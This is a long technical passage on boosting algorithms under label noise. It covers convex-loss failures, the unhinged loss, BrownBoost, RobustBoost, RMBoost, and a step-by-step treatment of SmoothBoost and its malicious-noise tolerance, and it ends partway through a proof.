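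That success is easy to achieve on this dataset, because all four clean labels are positive and a tree with a single leaf classifies them perfectly. A more general result in the paper is stronger evidence. Uniform noise moves the share of positive labels in a leaf towards ½ but never across it, so each leaf keeps its prediction. The same holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers on Long and Servedio's points. In small experiments with four losses, the linear votes fell to 50 percent accuracy once γ was below a threshold, which tended to rise with the noise. Trees and nearest neighbours were unaffected.

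The leaf argument makes two assumptions that limit how far it applies to real data. It requires uniform noise, since an adversary can concentrate false labels in one small leaf and change its majority. It also assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution. In a finite sample, a tree can isolate a single mislabelled example, as in the poisoning attack on random forests. Trees also need more rounds in ModaBoost's guarantee, a number exponential in the number needed for linear votes, although other flexible models, such as branching programs, avoid this increase.

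Both sides are right. A convex loss with a rigid model can fail completely under mild noise. A flexible model removes that failure but brings back the risk of fitting individual false labels.

### A convex loss that can go negative

Another reply is to keep the linear vote and change the loss. Long and Servedio's definition requires φ(z) to approach 0 for large margins. In 2015, Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues dropped this condition and proposed the *unhinged loss*, φ(z) = 1 − z, which decreases without bound as the margin grows.

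Its expected value under uniform noise is

(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z.

Noise therefore only makes the line less steep. Among votes up to a given length, any vote that minimises the loss on clean data also minimises it on noisy data. On the four examples above, the minimiser points in the direction (1 + 3γ, 3γ) at any noise rate below ½ and classifies all four correctly.

But a loss that is unaffected by noise can still be inaccurate. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) gave a dataset on which the unhinged loss fails with no noise at all. All its labels are again positive. One quarter of the weight is at (1, 0), one quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), and half at (γ, −2γ), with γ below 0.0901. The sign of the first coordinate classifies every point correctly. Minimizing the unhinged loss instead gives a weight vector that is the weighted average of the points,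 each multiplied by its label. For γ = 0.05 this is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the points at (γ, −2γ) a score of −0.006 and so misclassifies them. The error is 50 percent with or without noise, so the robustness guarantee holds but is of no use here.

For boosting, the unhinged loss has a defect: it is a straight line, so its slope is the same everywhere. Every example therefore keeps the same weight, and the weak learner may return the same hypothesis in every round. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example is a worst case. It still shows that a booster has to react to mistakes. The difficulty is doing so without reacting to false labels indefinitely.

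### BrownBoost: a deadline for every example

Yoav Freund's answer was to raise the weight of a misclassified example only while there is still a chance of getting it right. The idea goes back to his boost-by-majority algorithm of 1995, which fixes the number of rounds T in advance and gives every hypothesis an equal vote. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, describe its potential as a recursion:

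Φ(i, t) = (½ + γ) · Φ(i + 1, t + 1) + (½ − γ) · Φ(i − 1, t + 1).

Here i measures the margin and γ is the weak learner's advantage. After the last round, the potential Φ is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for any other. Φ is thus the probability that an example ends up misclassified if each remaining hypothesis classifies it correctly with probability ½ + γ.

The weight of an example reflects how much the next vote can change this probability. An example gets little weight when the votes so far favour its label by a wide margin, because the next vote is unlikely to change the outcome. It also gets little weight when the votes are so far against its label that the remaining rounds can't reverse them. In a region that the booster has learned well, the votes go further against a mislabelled example's label with every round, until its weight is so small that the algorithm has in effect given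 up on it.

Boost-by-majority is impractical because the user has to know γ and T beforehand. BrownBoost, which Freund published in 2001, replaces the rounds with a continuous clock t that runs from 0 to 1. The potential of an example with margin s becomes

Φ(s, t) = ½ · [1 − erf((s + 2√β(1 − t)) / √(2(1 − t)))],

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and β is a constant that the user sets. As with the convex losses, the weight is the steepness of the potential at the current margin:

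w(s, t) ∝ exp(−(s + 2√β(1 − t))² / (2(1 − t))).

This is a bell curve that peaks at a moderately negative margin. As time runs out, the peak moves towards zero and the curve narrows. Suppose the user accepts that 10 percent of examples will be wrong, which makes 2√β about 1.28. The table gives the weight at three points in time, as a percentage of the peak. The last column gives AdaBoost's weight as a multiple of its weight at margin zero.

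| Margin | BrownBoost, t = 0.1 | BrownBoost, t = 0.5 | BrownBoost, t = 0.9 | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.4% | 0.1% | about 0 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 48% | 66% | 92% | 1 |
| −1 | 99% | 88% | 2% | 2.7 |
| −2 | 67% | 16% | about 0 | 7.4 |
| −4 | 1% | about 0 | about 0 | 55 |

Early on, the booster still gives a lot of weight to an example with a margin of −2. Near the end, it gives that example almost no weight and weights mainly the examples close to the boundary.

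In each round, BrownBoost solves two equations to set the vote α of the new hypothesis and the time step Δt, which is how far the clock advances. One equation makes the new hypothesis no better than random guessing under the updated weights, as AdaBoost's update does. The other keeps the average potential of the training examples constant. The clock therefore advances further in rounds where the weak learner finds a better hypothesis.

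BrownBoost guarantees that if the clock reaches 1, the training error equals the *error goal* ε that the user chose. This follows because the average potential stays constant. At t = 0 every margin is zero, so the average is Φ(0, 0), which the user sets to ε through β. At t = 1 the potential is 1 for negative margins and 0 for positive ones, so the average is the training error.

RobustBoost, from 2009, has a potential of the same shape, ½ · [1 − erf((s − μ(t))/σ(t))], but with a different centre μ(t) and width σ(t). It also has a margin goal θ, the target minimum margin for the examples it does not give up on.

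None of this proves that BrownBoost tolerates noise. Long and Servedio's theorem covers only convex potentials, and they left open whether a similar result holds for non-convex ones. The guarantee about the error goal counts mistakes against the labels in the data, including false ones, and does not determine which examples the booster abandons. Examples with flipped labels are natural candidates when the noise is random. But a rare kind of clean example can also have a very negative margin, and an adversary could place corrupted examples near the boundary, where the weights stay high until the end.

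### Tests of BrownBoost and RobustBoost

The user also has to guess the noise rate, and the results depend heavily on that guess. Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran both algorithms on a version of Long and Servedio's 21-feature data with 30 percent of the labels flipped. With an error goal of 28 percent, the clock stalled at about 0.26 and the classifiers got 28 percent of the training examples wrong, judged by the true labels. With a goal of 32 percent, the clock passed 0.8 and the error was zero. At 10 percent noise, a goal of 12 percent was high enough for RobustBoost, but BrownBoost still had an error of 14 percent.

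Their remedy is to start with an error goal of zero and raise it slightly whenever the clock stops advancing. They compared these adaptive versions with AdaBoost and LogitBoost, using 1,600 training examples, 200 rounds and ten repetitions. The table shows the percentage test error, measured against the true labels. The "narrow" data have the smallest separation between the classes, and the "wide" data have a larger one.

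| Data and noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 10% | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow, 20% | 23 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Narrow, 30% | 24 | 24 | 9 | 12 |
| Wide, 10% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wide, 20% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wide, 30% | 12 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

All four algorithms had perfect accuracy without noise. On the narrow data with 30 percent noise, AdaBoost and LogitBoost stopped improving after about 50 rounds because they put heavy weights on large-margin examples with flipped labels. BrownBoost and RobustBoost had sharply reduced those weights by round 100 and kept improving. The results on the wide data matched the thresholds calculated earlier, since convex boosters tolerate more noise when the margin is larger.

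These data were designed to defeat convex boosters, and the differences on natural data were much smaller. One test used Satimage, a set of satellite measurements, and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every positive is ranked above every negative. With 20 percent noise and 4,504 training examples, AdaBoost scored 0.968, LogitBoost 0.970, BrownBoost 0.975 and RobustBoost 0.972. With a quarter of the training data, the gap between AdaBoost and RobustBoost widened, with scores of 0.946 and 0.966. When all labels were correct and the full training set was used, giving up on examples lowered the score slightly, from 0.983 for both convex boosters to 0.977 for BrownBoost and 0.976 for RobustBoost.

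### Robust Minimax Boosting

In October 2025, Mazuelas and Álvarez proposed Robust Minimax Boosting (RMBoost). It looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a set of plausible distributions, and does not start from a potential function. A distribution is plausible if, for every base classifier h, the expected value of y · h(x) is within λ of its average on the training sample. The default is λ = 1/√n for n examples.

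This problem turns out to be equivalent to a linear program. The booster chooses votes α to minimise

½ − (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢF(xᵢ) + λ · Σⱼ |αⱼ|, subject to −½ ≤ F(x) ≤ ½ for every input x.

The first two terms reward a high average margin, exactly as the unhinged loss does, but here every score must lie between −½ and ½. The booster therefore cannot offset bad margins on some examples with very large margins on others, and one flipped label can reduce the average by only a limited amount.

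The method still proceeds in rounds. After solving the program for the current base classifiers, it derives new weights for the weak learner from the constraints. An example whose score is strictly between the limits keeps its original weight of 1/n, even if it is misclassified. Weights change only for examples at a limit. If such an example is correctly classified, the algorithm may reverse its label to stop further hypotheses from pushing its score too high.

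The noise model covers any pattern of label flips, including an adversary who always flips the labels of particular inputs, but it leaves the inputs themselves intact. Let P be the overall probability that a training label is false. The main theorem compares RMBoost's error with the error of an ideal version, trained on unlimited clean data. Apart from terms that shrink with more data and more exact optimisation, the excess is at most

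2P · Σⱼ |αⱼ − αⱼ*|,

where α* are the ideal votes. A second bound replaces 2P with a quantity that depends on how unevenly the noise is spread, and under uniform noise that quantity is zero.

For adversarial flips, the guarantee weakens as the votes get larger. If α and α* differ by a total of 2, then 10 percent false labels can add as much as 40 percentage points of error, which leaves little of the guarantee. Weak hypotheses tend to need large votes. If the best vote has a margin of only 0.1 when its weights add up to 1, the weights must add up to 5 to reach a score of ½.

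The comparison is also with the ideal RMBoost, not with the best vote. This distinction matters on Long and Servedio's four examples. With γ = 0.05, λ close to zero, and the limits imposed at the training inputs, as in the algorithm, the program's solution is the vote (0.5, 1.9). This vote gives each penalizer a score of −0.07, so it misclassifies half of the clean examples, with or without noise. The penalty λ can prevent this. At 10 percent noise, its default value keeps α₂ at zero until the sample has about 1,100 examples. Another theorem compares RMBoost with the best possible classifier, but it requires base classifiers whose combined votes can closely approximate that classifier, and the two coordinates are not rich enough for this.

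Mazuelas and Álvarez tested RMBoost against eight other boosters, including BrownBoost and RobustBoost, on eight common datasets. The table shows the average error in percent, with clean labels and with 10 percent of training labels flipped at random.

| Dataset | AdaBoost, clean | LogitBoost, clean | RMBoost, clean | AdaBoost, noisy | LogitBoost, noisy | RMBoost, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
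| Titanic | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| German | 24 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| Blood | 24 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| Credit | 14 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| Diabetes | 27 | 26 | 26 | 31 | 29 | 27 |
| Raisin | 15 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| QSAR | 14 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Climate | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Mean | 18.3 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 19.7 |

Noise added 3.9 points to AdaBoost's mean error, 3.2 to LogitBoost's and 1.8 to RMBoost's. Most of the individual errors have standard deviations between 2 and 6 points, so a gap on one dataset is weak evidence. Under noise, RMBoost had the highest error of the three on QSAR, but its error rose less than AdaBoost's on seven of the eight datasets.

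With unlimited data, uniform noise does not change the minimiser of the quadratic loss (1 − z)², as is also true of the unhinged loss. The mean error of XGBoost with the quadratic loss rose by only 1.8 points under noise, as little as RMBoost's. But its error was higher than AdaBoost's both on clean labels, at 21.4 percent, and on noisy labels, at 23.3 percent.

For adversarial noise, the experiment flipped the labels of the training examples with the largest margins, which Long and Servedio's construction identifies as most harmful. On the Credit dataset, AdaBoost's error rose faster with the noise rate under these flips than under random ones, while RMBoost's rose only mildly under both. The attack follows a fixed rule and does not adapt to RMBoost, so it is weaker than the adversary in the theorem. RMBoost also has to solve a linear program in every round, and the RMBoost paper acknowledges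 that this scales poorly with the number of training examples compared with AdaBoost or LogitBoost.

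## The SmoothBoost algorithm step by step

SmoothBoost limits how much weight an example can have but, unlike BrownBoost, does not lower the weight once the vote has gone too far against the example's label. An example that every hypothesis gets wrong stays at the maximum weight until the end. Servedio presented the algorithm at a conference in 2001 and published the journal version in 2003.

### Measures and κ-smooth distributions

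SmoothBoost stores a number between 0 and 1 for each of the m training examples. Such an assignment M is a *measure*, and |M| is its total over the sample. The numbers need not add up to 1, so the booster divides each by the total before it runs the weak learner:

D(j) = M(j) / |M|.

This division discards the total, which SmoothBoost uses to decide when to stop. The distribution is uniform whether every example has measure 1 or every example has measure 0.1, but the totals are m and m/10 respectively. *QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the average |M|/m the *density* of the measure.

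A distribution over a sample of m examples is *κ-smooth* if no example has a weight above 1/(κm), which is 1/κ times the uniform weight. With 1,000 examples and κ = 0.05, the limit is 0.02 per example, 20 times the uniform weight. The most concentrated distribution allowed puts 0.02 on each of 50 examples and nothing on the other 950. Setting κ = 1 allows only the uniform distribution, while κ = 1/m allows every distribution.

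If a measure M has density at least κ, its total is at least κm. Each M(j) is at most 1, so no weight in the normalized distribution exceeds 1/(κm). Conversely, any κ-smooth distribution D comes from the measure κm · D(j), whose values are at most 1 and whose density is exactly κ. A booster can therefore guarantee κ-smoothness by checking that the density stays at least κ.

A smooth booster gives its weak learner only κ-smooth distributions, so the weak learner doesn't have to work on any others. This matters even on clean data. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi et al., 2024) gives the example of DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), which have known weak learners under smooth distributions but not under all distributions.

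### The algorithm

Besides the sample and the weak learner, SmoothBoost takes three numbers:

- κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of training errors that the user will accept. It also sets the cap on the weights.
- γ, below ½, is the advantage that the weak learner guarantees.
- θ, between 0 and γ, is the margin that the final vote should exceed on nearly all examples. Servedio sets it to γ/(2 + γ), which is slightly less than γ/2.

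Every example j starts with measure M₁(j) = 1 and a running score N₀(j) = 0. Round t then goes as follows:

1. Add up the measure. If |Mₜ| is below κm, stop.
2. Divide by the total to get the distribution Dₜ(j) = Mₜ(j)/|Mₜ|.
3. Run the weak learner on Dₜ. It returns a hypothesis hₜ with values between −1 and 1 and an advantage of at least γ under Dₜ.
4. Update every running score: Nₜ(j) = Nₜ₋₁(j) + yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) − θ.
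5. Set the next measure: Mₜ₊₁(j) = 1 if Nₜ(j) is negative, and (1 − γ)^(Nₜ(j)/2) otherwise.

If the algorithm stops after T completed rounds, it outputs the sign of f(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ(x).

In step 4, the product of label and prediction is positive when the hypothesis is right. The step subtracts θ from this product, so the score rises only when the product exceeds θ. With θ = 0.091, a hypothesis that returns 0.05 on a positive example has the correct sign but still lowers that example's score by 0.041. The running score is thus the net amount by which the hypotheses so far have exceeded or fallen short of the target margin on that example.

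Step 5 turns the score into a measure. While the score is positive, each increase of 2 in the score multiplies the measure by 1 − γ. When the score is negative, the measure stays at 1.

All the hypotheses have an equal vote. Izdebski and de Wolf (2020), in *Improved Quantum Boosting*, point out that SmoothBoost, unlike AdaBoost, therefore never has to calculate a hypothesis's weighted error. But SmoothBoost uses γ in its update, so the user has to supply it. A user who doesn't know γ can start with a high guess and keep lowering it until the training error is small enough. If each guess is half the previous one, the limit on the number of rounds roughly quadruples each time, so the last attempt takes most of the computation.

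### Two examples traced

Let γ = 0.2, so that θ = 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.091. Suppose every hypothesis returns +1 or −1. Every hypothesis classifies example A correctly, so A's score rises by 0.909 each round. Every hypothesis misclassifies example B, as might happen if B is mislabelled, so B's score falls by 1.091 each round.

| Rounds completed | Score of A | Measure of A | Score of B | Measure of B | Weight of B relative to A |
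|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −1.09 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 0.60 | −5.45 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 0.36 | −10.91 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 18.18 | 0.13 | −21.82 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 27.27 | 0.05 | −32.73 | 1 | 21 |

B's share of the distribution grows only because A's measure shrinks, since B's own measure never increases. The share grows much more slowly than in AdaBoost, where five rounds with a weighted error of 0.3 would leave B with 69 times the weight of A.

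The score keeps falling below zero even though the measure stays at 1, which delays the drop in measure for examples that the booster learns late. Suppose the first five hypotheses get an example wrong and all later ones get it right. Its score is −5.45 after round 5, and six correct predictions bring it back to zero. The measure stays at 1 throughout and drops to 0.90 only after the seventh correct prediction. With Servedio's choice of θ, 1 + γ correct predictions offset each wrong one.

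### The cap needs a ceiling and a floor

SmoothBoost is smooth because step 5 never sets a measure above 1, and step 1 allows a round to continue only if the measures total at least κm. Every weight the weak learner receives is therefore at most 1/(κm).

The argument needs both the ceiling of 1 on each example's weight and the floor of κm on the total weight. LogitBoost has the same ceiling but no such floor, so the corrupted examples' share of the total weight can still grow as the clean examples' weights shrink.

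For example, suppose that κ = 0.05 and that 1 percent of a sample behaves like B and the other 99 percent like A. The average measure falls as the measures of the clean examples fall. After 31 rounds it is 0.053, still above κ, so the booster runs a 32nd round. In that round, the 1 percent have 19 percent of the total weight, and each of these examples has a weight of 19/m. After round 32 the average is 0.049, below κ, and the algorithm stops. Without this stopping rule, if the same pattern continued, the 1 percent would have 62 percent of the weight after 50 rounds, with every measure still at or below 1.

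The floor also makes it practical to use weak learners that take random examples as input and can't use a list of weights. To draw an example from Dₜ, Izdebski and de Wolf pick an example j uniformly, keep it with probability Mₜ(j), and otherwise try again. Each attempt succeeds with probability equal to the average measure, which is at least κ, so a draw takes at most 1/κ attempts on average, or at most 20 when κ = 0.05.

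### The margin guarantee

When SmoothBoost stops, fewer than κm training examples have a margin of θ or less. The proof starts from the final running score. Adding up step 4 over all T rounds gives

N_T(j) = Σₜ (yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) − θ) = T · (yⱼf(xⱼ) − θ).

If the margin yⱼf(xⱼ) is at most θ, then N_T(j) is zero or negative, and step 5 sets the example's measure to 1. Each such example therefore adds 1 to the total |M_{T+1}|. The algorithm stopped because that total was below κm, so there are fewer than κm such examples.

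A misclassified example has a negative margin, so it is one of these examples, and the training error is also below κ. By the same counting argument, the training error of the current vote after any round is at most the current average measure, which also controls the cap.

For κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the target margin θ is 0.048. If each hypothesis returns +1 or −1, this means that on more than 95 percent of the examples, more than 52.4 percent of the hypotheses return the given label.

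The same parameter determines both the weight cap and the accuracy. Reducing training error from 5 percent to 1 percent requires raising the cap on individual weights from 20/m to 100/m. Servedio shows that no booster can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

Neither proof so far depends on the quality of the hypotheses. The distributions are smooth even if the weak learner returns useless hypotheses, and the margin guarantee holds whenever the algorithm stops. The weak learner's advantage affects only whether and when the algorithm stops. "Error" here means disagreement with the sample labels, including any false ones.

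### Why the algorithm stops

If every hypothesis has an advantage of at least γ and θ = γ/(2 + γ), the number of rounds satisfies

T < 2 / (κγ²√(1 − γ)).

Servedio proves this by bounding one sum from below and from above:

S = Σₜ Σⱼ Mₜ(j) · yⱼ · hₜ(xⱼ).

The sum S adds up label times prediction over all rounds and examples, counting each example according to its measure at the time.

**The lower bound** comes from the weak learner. Because yⱼ is +1 or −1 and hₜ(xⱼ) lies between them, |hₜ(xⱼ) − yⱼ| equals 1 − yⱼhₜ(xⱼ). Substituting this into the definition of advantage gives Σⱼ Dₜ(j)yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) ≥ 2γ. Multiplying by |Mₜ| and adding up the rounds gives

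S ≥ 2γ · Σₜ |Mₜ|.

**The upper bound** comes from the rule that sets the measure:

S < 2m / (γ√(1 − γ)) + γ · Σₜ |Mₜ|.

Combining the two gives γ · Σₜ |Mₜ| < 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)), so the total measure over all rounds is less than 2m/(γ²√(1 − γ)). Each completed round adds at least κm to this total, because otherwise the algorithm would have stopped. Dividing the limit on the total by κm therefore gives the bound on T.

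Most of the work is in proving the upper bound. By step 4, yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) is the change in the running score plus θ. The θ terms contribute θ · Σₜ |Mₜ| to S. For each example, it remains to show that

Σₜ Mₜ · (Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁) < 2 / (γ√(1 − γ)) + (γ − θ) · Σₜ Mₜ.

The left side multiplies each change in the score by the measure used in that round. To bound it, we plot the example's score against time, joining successive rounds with straight lines. Wherever the line rises through some range of scores and at another time falls through the same range, we pair the two segments. Once no more pairs are possible, the remaining segments all rise if the final score is positive and all fall if it is negative.

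#### Paired segments

The contributions of the two segments in a pair don't quite cancel, because the booster sets the measure at the start of each round and keeps it fixed while the score changes. If the measure followed the score continuously, it would be the same on both segments and their contributions would cancel.

The example with γ = 0.2 shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose the first hypothesis classifies an example correctly and the second gets it wrong. In round 1 the score rises from 0 to 0.909 with a measure of 1, which contributes 0.909. In round 2 the score falls back to 0 and slightly below, with a measure of 0.904. The fall from 0.909 to 0 contributes −0.821, so the rise and this part of the fall add up to 0.088.

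A single round can raise the score by at most 1 − θ or lower it by at most 1 + θ. If a rising and a falling segment cover the same range, the falling round started at most 2 points higher than the rising one. Raising the score by 2 points multiplies the measure by at least 1 − γ, which is why the exponent in step 5 contains N/2. If the range has height Δ and the measure on the rising segment is M_a, the pair therefore contributes at most γ · M_a · Δ.

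Servedio then converts Δ into time. Let the rising segment take up a fraction ℓ_a of its round, and let the falling segment have measure M_b and take up a fraction ℓ_b. Since Δ is at most (1 − θ)ℓ_a and also at most (1 + θ)ℓ_b, there are two upper bounds on the pair's contribution:

- γ(1 − θ) · M_a · ℓ_a, from the rising segment;
- γ(1 + θ)/(1 − γ) · M_b · ℓ_b, from the falling segment.

Any weighted average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound. Servedio gives the first a weight of (1 + γ)/2 and the second a weight of (1 − γ)/2. He chooses θ = γ/(2 + γ) because it makes both coefficients equal to γ(1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is γ − θ. The segments within any one round have a total length of at most 1, so all the pairs together contribute at most (γ − θ) · Σₜ Mₜ.

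#### Leftover segments

If the leftover segments fall, their contribution is negative and the bound holds easily. If they rise, they cover the scores from 0 to the final score exactly once. Their contribution is then roughly the area under the curve (1 − γ)^(z/2), which is finite even if the score rises forever:

∫₀^∞ (1 − γ)^(z/2) dz = −2 / ln(1 − γ) < 2/γ.

The score can rise by almost 1 during a round while the measure stays at its starting value. Dividing by √(1 − γ) allows for this and gives the term 2/(γ√(1 − γ)).

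Example A from the table has no pairs because its score only rises. Its contributions start at 0.909 and shrink by about 10 percent per round, so they can never add up to more than 9.4, which is below the bound of 11.2 for γ = 0.2. Example B contributes −1.091 in every round. An example's total positive contribution is thus limited, however well it is learned, whereas the weak learner's advantage requires the sample's total contribution to grow in every round.

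### The price compared with AdaBoost

AdaBoost's bound on the training error is multiplied by at most exp(−2γ²) each round, so it reaches κ within ln(1/κ)/(2γ²) rounds. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.1, in rounded figures.

| Accepted error κ | Highest weight in SmoothBoost | Rounds, SmoothBoost | Rounds, AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10/m | 2,100 | 115 |
| 0.05 | 20/m | 4,200 | 150 |
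| 0.01 | 100/m | 21,000 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 1,000/m | 211,000 | 345 |

At κ = 0.05, SmoothBoost's bound is 28 times AdaBoost's. The difference comes almost entirely from κ. Both bounds grow with 1/γ², and Blanc and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that no booster, smooth or not, can avoid this factor. But halving κ doubles SmoothBoost's bound and adds only about 35 rounds to AdaBoost's.

For the same reason, SmoothBoost is a poor way to reach zero training error. That would require κ below 1/m, so the bound on the number of rounds would be proportional to m. The cap of 1/(κm) would also have no effect, because it would be above 1.

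The bound on SmoothBoost's rounds is often pessimistic. It counts each round as using only κm of the budget, although the first round uses m and the other early rounds use nearly as much. In the worst case, the total weight falls quickly and then stays just above κm for thousands of rounds. If each hypothesis were instead right on a random 60 percent of the examples, SmoothBoost would stop after about 450 rounds at κ = 0.05, roughly a tenth of the bound. It would still be slower than AdaBoost, partly because its updates are smaller. With γ = 0.1, a wrong prediction raises an example's weight relative to a correctly classified one by 11 percent in SmoothBoost (while both scores are positive) and by 50 percent in AdaBoost at a weighted error of 0.4.

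The margin target also increases the number of rounds. With θ = 0, Servedio obtains a bound of roughly 4/(3κγ²), or about 2,700 rounds at κ = 0.05. The final vote would still be right on more than 95 percent of the training examples, but possibly by very narrow majorities.

A wide margin can be worth the extra rounds because it helps bound the error on new data. According to Izdebski and de Wolf, the VC dimension of a vote over T hypotheses grows slightly faster than T. A guarantee based on VC dimension therefore requires more training examples the longer the booster runs. The margin-based guarantee that Servedio uses for linear threshold functions depends on θ instead and does not get worse with the number of rounds.

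In 2001, Servedio left open whether a booster could be as smooth as SmoothBoost and need only O(ln(1/κ)/γ²) rounds. Satyen Kale's 2007 smooth booster achieves this, and Abbas and colleagues list it as needing the same order of rounds as AdaBoost.

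## From capped weights to tolerance of malicious and nasty noise

SmoothBoost's cap on single weights also limits the total weight of the corrupted examples. If an adversary corrupts a share η of the m examples, there are ηm corrupted examples, and under a κ-smooth distribution none of them has a weight above 1/(κm). Together they hold at most

ηm · 1/(κm) = η/κ.

This limit holds in every round, whichever examples the adversary corrupts, and the corrupted weight can come close to it. In the earlier example with κ = 0.05, the 1 percent of examples that every hypothesis got wrong could hold at most 20 percent of the weight, and they held 19 percent in the last round.

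Servedio's example has a weak learner that tolerates 10 percent noise and a sample with 1 percent noise. A cap of 10/m on each weight corresponds to κ = 0.1, so the corrupted weight never exceeds 0.01/0.1 = 10 percent, and the weak learner succeeds in every round. But κ is also the accepted training error, so the final vote may disagree with up to 10 percent of the labels.

Let η₀ be the share of corrupted weight that the weak learner tolerates. The booster needs η/κ ≤ η₀, so at most a fraction κη₀ of the sample may be corrupted. The table compares this bound with the Kearns–Li limit on the noise rate for the same error.

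| Accepted training error κ | Cap on each weight | Tolerated share, η₀ = 10% | Tolerated share, η₀ = 1% | Kearns–Li limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10/m | 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 20/m | 0.5% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 100/m | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

A better weak learner narrows the gap but can't close it, because the Kearns–Li limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to weak learners too. For an error ε just below ½, the limit is just below one third, so η₀ is below one third for most concept classes. For these classes, the training error that this argument guarantees is therefore more than three times the noise rate.

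### What the weak learner has to tolerate

However tightly the weights are capped, the weak learner must tolerate some corrupted data, because even the uniform distribution, the smoothest possible, puts a fraction η of its weight on corrupted examples.

The weak learner must tolerate malicious noise. When it receives random examples drawn from the booster's distribution Dₜ, each example is corrupted with probability at most η/κ, and otherwise it is a correctly labelled example from the clean part of Dₜ. This is malicious noise at a rate of at most η/κ. Because the clean part of Dₜ changes from round to round, the weak learner must tolerate this noise on every distribution that the booster might produce.

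SmoothBoost's analysis assumed an advantage of γ over the whole weighted sample, including the false labels. An advantage of γ on the clean part is enough. The upper bound in the analysis holds for each example separately, whatever the hypotheses do, so one can add it up over the clean examples alone. The corrupted examples have a total measure of at most ηm, which leaves the clean ones at least (κ − η)m in every round. The limit on the number of rounds then becomes

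T < 2 / ((κ − η)γ²√(1 − γ)).

With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this limit is only 11 percent higher than before.

Some weak learners tolerate noise by design. Servedio's weak learner for linear threshold functions uses a weighted average of the examples, and it tolerates corrupted examples whose total weight is as large as the advantage it guarantees.

Other weak learners can gain some tolerance through repetition, an idea Kearns and Li used for ordinary learners. The booster draws many small batches from Dₜ, runs the weak learner on each, and keeps a hypothesis that does well on the full weighted sample. If 5 percent of the weight is corrupted and a batch has 50 examples, the probability that the batch is entirely clean is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 1 in 13.

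The false labels can distort the comparison between hypotheses, but only by a limited amount. If a hypothesis has advantage γ on the clean part and a share β of the weight is corrupted, its advantage on the whole weighted sample is at least

(1 − β)γ − β/2.

For γ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this is 0.07, so the booster can accept the first hypothesis that reaches 0.07. The method stops working when β approaches 2γ, or when batches are so large that clean ones are too rare. In general, Blanc and colleagues state in their paper on nasty noise that an efficient learner that needs n clean examples can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about (log n)/n, provided this rate is at most on the order of the target error.

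### From the sample to new data

Servedio applied his method only to linear threshold functions. Blanc and colleagues state the general theorem, which they describe as implicit in his paper. Suppose an efficient weak learner for a concept class has advantage γ under malicious noise at rate η₀, for every distribution. Then an algorithm can learn the class to any error ε under malicious noise at a rate proportional to η₀ε, in time polynomial in 1/γ, 1/ε and the number of input features.

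Servedio's parameters give a constant of 1/8. He runs SmoothBoost with κ = ε/4, which allows a corrupted share of εη₀/4 in the sample. The number of corrupted examples varies by chance, so he assumes a noise rate of half that, εη₀/8. The vote then misclassifies fewer than εm/4 of the training examples. At least half of the sample is clean, so the vote misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the clean examples. The other ε/2 of the allowed error covers the difference between the sample and the distribution D.

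For ε = 10 percent and η₀ = 10 percent, the tolerated noise rate is one eighth of 1 percent. It is this low mostly because the proof is simple. In a very large sample, chance variation is negligible and the final error is at most about κ/(1 − η), so the tolerated rate is close to 1 percent, as in the table.

The weak learner may also fail by chance in any round. If the probability of failure in each round is one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in 4,200 rounds is at most 0.42 percent.

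Servedio's guarantees also hold for the strong malicious adversary, because the bound of η/κ depends only on how many examples are corrupted.

### Why the cap cannot be much lower

A lower cap at the same accuracy would protect the weak learner better, but Servedio proved that SmoothBoost's cap is optimal up to a constant factor. The proof shows that a booster with a much lower cap could learn at noise rates where Kearns and Li proved learning impossible.

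Suppose a booster reaches a training error of κ with no weight above 1/(64κm), which is 1/64 of SmoothBoost's cap. Servedio applies it to a problem with four inputs, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two possible targets. One target labels each input with its first coordinate, and the other uses the second. The targets agree on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and disagree on the other two, so the Kearns–Li limit applies.

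The weak learner returns the coordinate, or its negation, that agrees best with the weighted labels. The correct coordinate is wrong only on corrupted examples. If those examples have at most a quarter of the weight, the weak learner's choice has an error of at most ¼, and therefore an advantage of at least ¼.

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Set κ = ε/4, so that no weight exceeds 1/(16εm), and let the malicious noise rate be 2ε.
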